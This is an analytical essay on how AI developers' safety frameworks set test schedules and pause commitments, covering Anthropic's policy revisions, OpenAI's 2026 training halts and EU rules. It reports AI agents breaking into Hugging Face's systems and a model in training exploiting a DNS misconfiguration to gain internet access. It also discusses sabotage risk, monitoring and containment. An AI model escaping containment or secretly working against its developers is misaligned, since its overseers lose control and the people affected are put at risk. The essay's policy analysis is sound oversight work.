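In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which describe the capabilities of the company's models, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, even if it has not released a model in that time. When it releases a model, it separately publishes a system card describing tests of that model.

Anthropic has two rules for models that arrive between Risk Reports. If it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This second rule covers the risk that a model might undermine its developers'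 control and the risk that it might automate AI research.

The 30 days run from the day Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, not from the day its staff start using the model. If staff start using it on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May, after three months of use. The nuclear rule on missed tests has the same weakness, since its time limit starts only when somebody notices the missed test. A deadline counted from first use would be harder to postpone, even if it had to be longer.

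The schedule applies to reports, whereas the earlier versions set intervals for evaluations. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy sets no limit on how old those results can be. Anthropic could in principle cite the original results for a model that has been in use for a year and explain why they still hold.

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a Risk Report now describes Anthropic's models and practices as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for months, and it was hard to include very recent changes. The coverage date is reasonable, and company accounts work the same way, but it can lengthen the wait before a new model appears in a report. If a report has a coverage date of 1 August and comes out on 31 August, a model released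 on 2 August may not appear in a Risk Report until the end of February, almost seven months later. The rules for models released between reports cover such a model only if Anthropic considers it significantly more capable or more dangerous.

Version 3.4 is the latest version of Anthropic's policy among the frameworks collected by September 2026 for *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which is discussed below. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, so a newer version may exist.

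### What happened after the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

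Five days later, Anthropic told American investors in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article partly credited to a bot, quotes the filing, which would itself be better evidence. Anthropic said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In a system card dated one day before the filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

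Less than four months passed between 15 July and the filing, so the next Risk Report may not have been due. The public learned of the change because the company was preparing to sell shares. On the day of METR's review, co-founder Sam McCandlish had also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scheduled tests of individual models might not have revealed the change sooner, because Anthropic's decision depended on the speed of progress across many models.

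That speed is also a reason to revisit the interval. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and estimated that benchmark scores for its models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would have to publish a report about every 3.2 months to keep the same amount of progress between reports as six months used to allow, or every 2.1 to 4 months across the confidence interval. Its policy permits more frequent reports but does not require them. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of danger, so the calculation shows only how much less a fixed interval now protects against surprises.

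### Did the commitment get weaker?

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Much of the anger concerns Anthropic's changed commitment to pause development, which the next section covers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also objected to the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote alongside its policy, saying it contained no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

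The criticism matters beyond Anthropic because legislators who copy a company's testing schedule may also copy its loopholes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic answers partly that precise rules went out of date. Its most accurate tests changed so often that it stopped asking its board to approve them in advance, and it dropped some detailed testing methods because new research could make them obsolete. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports partly do this. The company must share unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, and it must get an outside review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits information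 important for judging the risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied to Calvin by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biology questions.

Those decisions are evidence that the company takes safety seriously, but they do not help an outsider tell whether a test is overdue. Anthropic could admit to being three days late in 2024 because the rule set a numerical time limit. A rule that depends on noticing when a model is "significantly" more capable gives no date from which to measure a delay. The critics are right that the commitment on timing is weaker than in 2023, although the public now gets a fuller account of the risks.

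In November 2026 Amodei proposed an industry-wide law requiring companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before they start training it or using it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would close the gap in the 30-day rule, which allows the analysis to follow months of use.

### Other developers

Three other developers once gave numbers but have since dropped them. The table compares each developer's first rule with its most recent one that is reasonably clear.

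| Developer | First rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months (2023) | Risk Report every three to six months, plus analyses of significantly more capable or riskier models (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (2023) | Before releases that could reach a danger threshold, and after significant changes to how people can use a model (2025) |
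| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (2024) | Before a model's first release, and again after a material improvement (2025) |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance (2024) | Assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards (2026) |

The most recent framework in Zhu's collection is OpenAI's, from April 2025. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, so the table may not exactly match its current rule.

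These later rules have the advantage of putting the test just before many people gain access to the model. But if a developer releases a model and leaves it unchanged for a year, no fixed date requires the developer to test it again, however much elicitation improves. The rules also depend on the developer's view of what counts as a significant change or a material improvement.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, made the most specific promise. Its 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating AI systems every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. The sixfold trigger was badly defined, since a model that answers 40% of questions correctly cannot score six times higher on the same test. In July 2026 Naver replaced it with criteria based on a system's context, use and impact, and also dropped the quarterly schedule. For a company that builds many products on its models, assessing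 each use may well reveal more than repeating one general test, but Naver could have applied the new criteria every quarter.

Magic's policy, which includes the pledge to halt development described in the first section, has a simpler trigger: a score above 50% on a public set of programming problems. A test like this is cheap enough to run often, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat it. But programming skill is only indirect evidence of danger in other fields, such as biology.

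### The EU Code of Practice

Among outside bodies, the EU comes closest to setting a re-testing schedule for developers. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, a signatory must fully assess a model before putting it on the EU market. It must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as those based on time, training compute or new tools.

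The developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if, for instance, the model's capabilities, tools and access have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The second exception makes sense only if the old model will soon be withdrawn, since it could otherwise stay in use for years.

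Unlike the other schedules, the Code also requires a developer to update its report when it has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds. One of the listed examples is a major improvement in evaluation methods, so the new test in month three of the invented example could trigger the duty to update straight away. The update is due within a reasonable time, but the Code doesn't specify a number of days, so the length of the gap would depend on what the AI Office accepts as reasonable.

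Separate rules apply to the framework itself. According to Zhu, a signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months, give the AI Office each update within five business days, and include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". If the EU rule was the reason, a legal minimum led Microsoft to weaken a stricter voluntary promise. An overseer that sets a minimum could avoid this by asking developers to keep any shorter interval they have already adopted.

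### How visible the changes are

Zhu measured how often developers weaken their frameworks and whether they say so. Twelve developers have published a framework, and seven of them have published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how binding it was, what the developer had to disclose, or what followed from a result.

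Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the 75% would fall to 48%. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that developers loosen existing commitments more often than they tighten them, but the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily weaken by the same amount.

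For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some explanation of the revision other than a redline (a copy with every change marked). Those pairs contained 392 material changes. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, they would not. The explanations did not mention 30% of the changes, and for the other 34% they named only the general type of commitment affected.

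Of the weakenings, 70% were hard to identify, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. But developers left similar shares completely unmentioned, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Weakenings were apparently harder to identify because developers described them more vaguely, though Zhu does not claim that this was deliberate.

A Claude model made the first pass at coding the 710 entries, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and a sample of the rest. The same model repeated the work three times, and two other Claude models independently coded a sample of 50. Zhu was the only human coder and had also written the rules and the hypothesis. The two other models agreed almost perfectly with the final codes on whether a change was material. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the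 usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the share of changes with no mention at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the broader figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The broader figure is therefore much more reliable than its two parts. Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, so Anthropic's models coded a large part of the company's own record. Nothing in the study suggests that this skewed the results, but coding by other people, or at least by another company's model, would be a useful check.

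The study gives individual cases of evaluation timing but no overall rate, because it groups the timing of tests with the thresholds that count as dangerous. That category had 60 material changes with a published explanation. Developers did not fully identify 60% of these changes, including 18% that they did not mention at all. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their commitments in this category.

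Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger in version 3.0. When it announced that version, it described the new schedule of three to six months but did not mention that the trigger was gone, so a reader would have had to compare the two documents to notice. Anthropic has published a redline for every revision from version 2.2 onwards except this one, which is the largest. Naver, by contrast, said openly that it had replaced its performance trigger.

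A redline can show changes that written summaries leave out. When Anthropic later revised version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes that Zhu found. One of them, which Anthropic's written summaries did not mention, altered the comparison that decides whether a model used only inside the company belongs in a Risk Report.

California already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks. Zhu proposes also requiring them to list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. This would take little work, since the people who revise a framework already know what they are changing. A developer could still double a test interval, but customers and regulators would see the old interval next to the new one on the day it changed.

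## When AI developers cannot yet meet their own requirements

Safety frameworks also say what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. The developer then has to decide what to do about its own missed requirement, as if Kyushu Electric had decided whether its own reactor could keep running. The early frameworks that METR compared gave conditions for halting development and deployment. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to halt, and OpenAI has halted training twice.

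### Anthropic's earlier rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It defined thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy.

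If Anthropic's evaluators could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, in line with the court's reasoning in the car-emissions case. In the invented example, a developer with this rule would have to act as soon as its model failed the new test in month three, without waiting for the evaluation due in month six.

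If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve quicker or simpler interim measures, as long as they gave the same assurance. Anthropic might block certain answers, pass questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or move the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was theft. It would also stop training any model at least as capable as the one in question until its security met the standard.

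"The same level of assurance" is a demanding condition that the extra control-room operator at Davis-Besse would not have met. However, "promptly" was not defined as a number of days, and the executives who approved the measures worked for the company that would lose sales. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, but they did not need anyone else's approval.

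Anthropic delayed a release under an earlier version of this policy. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the imminent launch, even though rivals were preparing their own and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

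Three months later, Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for its more capable models. Anthropic says its engineers built better filters for dangerous content because of the policy. The rule seems to have worked when compliance required a week's delay or difficult but achievable engineering. Neither case showed what Anthropic would do if it could not build the safeguards.

### What version 3.0 changed

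Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile government from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

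Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, which it describes in an appendix on competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not have similar ones, but it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is comparable.

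Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it missed a requirement. Now it can continue after describing in a Risk Report how its safeguards differ from its recommendations. If its decision to continue depends partly on how little risk it adds to what other developers already cause, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which it could do even without a policy.

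### The argument about rivals

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause is a collective-action problem: each developer would be safer if all of them slowed down, but may lose by slowing down alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's statement that, if only some developers paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Developers that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

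Anthropic gives two further reasons. A single company may be unable to meet some of the old requirements, since the research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

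The collective-action problem is real, but every developer can use it to justify continuing. If three developers each promise to pause unless a rival continues without equivalent safeguards, and a fourth does so, all three are free to continue, and each can cite the others as a reason. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

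The argument also leaves out how a pause would affect others. GovAI notes that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted governments to address the collective-action problem. A Risk Report with the same conclusion would attract much less attention, especially if the company then released the model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

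Critics such as thezvi saw the change as a broken promise. Anthropic responds that the promise always had an exception. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have made the case for regulation to the US government.

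Few readers seem to have paid much attention to this exception, which was in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. When the piece was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quoted an earlier essay about delaying development "if needed" to get safeguards ready, and thought it would be strange to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

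The critics have the better case about the impression Anthropic gave, even if the company followed its policy as written. Customers or employees who relied on the headline promise lost something when Anthropic removed it.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the assessment for GovAI, reacted negatively at first but then became more positive. They thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the last, because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when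 they added a lot.

Anthropic could also have promised a pause of limited length, for instance up to two months, whatever its rivals did. It would have known in advance the most time it could lose, and outsiders could have checked whether it kept its word. In November 2026 it delayed training by at least six weeks without having made such a promise, which suggests that it could have kept one.

### When a test stops giving a clear answer

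A promise to stop at a threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it. By early 2026 it had become hard to tell whether a model had reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would require an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

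On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developers, for example by manipulating how they train its successors. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

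Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* judges the overall risk to be very low, based partly on three claims. Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trained this one, gave little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals. Pre-release tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals, but did find some misbehaviour in particular situations. The model could not have passed those tests by cheating, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

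METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which draws on an unredacted copy, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Anthropic then sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the company to update the public report to match.

This was a good response to an unclear test. A capability test can justify weaker safeguards only if it shows that the model lacks the capability. When it no longer shows that, the developer needs evidence about how the model behaves and whether the safeguards work. But the claim that models are unreliable weakens as developers make them more reliable. Anthropic should treat any safety argument that depends on this claim as temporary and state which results would invalidate it.

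Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for AI research with a single, higher one and stopped promising an affirmative case, according to GovAI. Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. There were respectable reasons for the change, but Anthropic removed the threshold just as its evaluators were finding it hard to say that their models were below it. Overseers should be suspicious when a developer removes a threshold that its systems are close to reaching.

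The results of biology tests had also become unclear. Anthropic said its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time they finish. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then by the end of an eight-month trial the newest models can complete tasks four times as long as the tested model can.

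Unclear results do not quite fit any of the reasons for an unmet test in the first section, because the test exists, assessors are available, and the model has taken it. More time will help only if somebody develops a better test. The earlier rule of treating an unclear result as a failure is therefore the safest default, and it gives the developer a reason to fund a better test. Anthropic reports that it has applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

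### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI's promise to stop depends on how dangerous a model is. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

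In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the pauses that followed. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. When OpenAI announced the pause in mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

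OpenAI also stopped research jobs that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It assessed individual jobs before letting them resume and prioritized moving safety research into secure environments. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, who leads research and safety at OpenAI, as saying that people could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

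Each job stayed off until it met the new standard, which is the reverse of a grace period. OpenAI could do this partly because the people affected worked for it and no customer lost a product. Even so, OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, almost all of the delay in an emergency now comes from deciding whether to order a stop. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so a model could continue for about an hour. By November, staff could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on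 OpenAI's own account.

The August measures did not prevent another escape. OpenAI says it happened on 20 September, though press reports disagree about the date. A research model in training exploited a mistake in how DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, was configured, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

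OpenAI decided on 28 September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In mid-November, OpenAI was still citing the model as one it had held back.

### A safety case before training continues

On the day it halted that rollout, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star"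 and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover how a developer discourages bad behaviour in training, how it contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
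- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the developer must immediately activate its plan for pausing every affected run.
- Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the developer publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

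The dissent report could be the most valuable of these. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's experts agreed about the cracks, and nobody was assigned to ask what else the inspection might find. The automatic pause is also well designed because it does not depend on a tired employee deciding to interrupt an expensive run.

The vetoes are harder to judge. They let one cautious person stop a run, but all the veto holders work for OpenAI, and a leader who uses the veto too often may not stay in the job. OpenAI partly addresses this by counting safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for training. The company was still introducing these practices when it published them, so there is little evidence yet of how they work under pressure.

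### What allowed training to resume

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. The company cut off internet access in the training environment, tightened its security, and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

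Reuters does not mention a completed safety case or an outside check of the fixes before training resumed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They said they had not verified the company's repairs.

OpenAI's test was serious enough to find real flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many websites use, but finding flaws does not reveal how many remain. A second, independent team can help estimate that number. Suppose OpenAI's agents find 10 flaws, an outside team also finds 10, and only 2 are on both lists. The outside team found a fifth of the flaws that OpenAI found, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which would put the total at roughly 50. Together, the two teams have found 18. If 9 flaws were on both lists,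 the estimated total would be about 11, with none or one remaining. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and it underestimates the total if both teams notice the same obvious ones. Even so, this estimate would have given OpenAI a better reason to restart than a list of repairs.

On 18 November, OpenAI described a more permanent system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside customers can use it. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on good behaviour and monitoring. This order is sensible because a model that fails a review can stay at the stage it has already reached. The reviews are internal, though, and OpenAI writes that its safety group and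 the board committee "may" review the decisions.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives his reasons: Anthropic wanted to strengthen security and improve how reliably its models follow human intentions. No particular incident prompted the decision. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress.

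Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The delay is therefore some evidence against the strongest version of the argument for version 3.0, that pausing alone makes no sense. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but investors did not regard the delay as a disaster.

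The table compares the pauses for which the company gave a length or a condition for restarting.

| Start | What stopped | Length | What would allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Tests showing that the model was below the threshold |
| August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
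| September 2026 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | No internet access, and repairs after escape tests |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |

Only the 2025 delay ended with a result measured against a threshold the company had published beforehand. In the other three cases, the developer judged, or will judge, more broadly whether it has done enough. Stopping was probably right each time, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer restarted because the model was safe or because waiting had become too expensive.

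### Proposals for shared rules

Both companies now want rules that would also apply to their rivals. Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and asks governments for shared "safety bars" that determine when development should slow or stop. He writes that developers should slow down if they cannot otherwise meet a bar. The requirements would apply only to the few well-funded companies with the most capable models.

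Lehane does not say how high any of these bars should be, how long a developer that missed one would have to comply, or what would happen to a model already in use. He promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, which leaves the decision with OpenAI until legislators pass a law.

Amodei's November essay is more specific about what should happen when developers fall short. He would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, though he still considers a general halt to AI development neither possible nor desirable. He also proposes risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

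Blocking works clearly for a model that nobody uses yet. It is less useful when the threshold or the test changes after release, because the regulator would have to withdraw a product that people depend on and may well give way, as Congress did with the railways. The law could avoid this by treating new and existing models differently. For example, it could block training above the threshold immediately, since no customer would lose anything, but let a released model stay in use for 30 days with its most dangerous functions switched off. A licensed tester would check those restrictions in the first week, and the model would be withdrawn on day 30 unless it had passed the test.

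A shared rule would also weaken the collective-action argument, at least among companies under the same law. It would not bind developers in other countries, which is one reason Lehane wants compatible international standards.

### Use inside the company

A developer that cannot release a model can often keep using it internally to write code, run experiments and build the next model. Halting a public rollout, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not by itself end this use.

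The companies' rules cover this stage unevenly. Anthropic's version 2.2 explicitly applied its deployment safeguards to employees as well as customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet legal requirements, and the risk procedures in it apply to models deployed externally but only "in some cases internally". The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but neither internal nor external deployment.

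OpenAI has since filled part of this gap. It began requiring a test of Astra's behaviour before wider use inside the company, and by November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. The safety review between research and internal use should also help. But these are company decisions that OpenAI can revise, just as Anthropic revised its promise to pause.

Internal use matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released. The model that reached the internet in September was still in training. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, which makes it more useful but also gives it more opportunities to do damage. A test required only before public release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm.

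An AI developer also loses less by missing a requirement if it can still use the model internally. A power company earns nothing from a closed reactor, but an AI developer can benefit from a model it is not allowed to sell. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of why Anthropic was developing its models faster than a year earlier. If a model held back from customers still helps to build its successor, the delay costs the developer revenue without slowing its work much, and the next model may arrive before the safeguards for the current one are finished.

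Treating internal use exactly like a public release would be excessive. A few thousand known employees are much less likely to seek help with a biological weapon than millions of anonymous customers, and the company can watch them more closely. A deadline tied to public release is therefore reasonable for testing that kind of misuse, as long as the weights are secure. But tests for the danger that a model escapes or sabotages research should come before employees connect it to the company's systems. An overseer could not enforce the second deadline from outside, because it could not know when internal use began, but the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could tell it.
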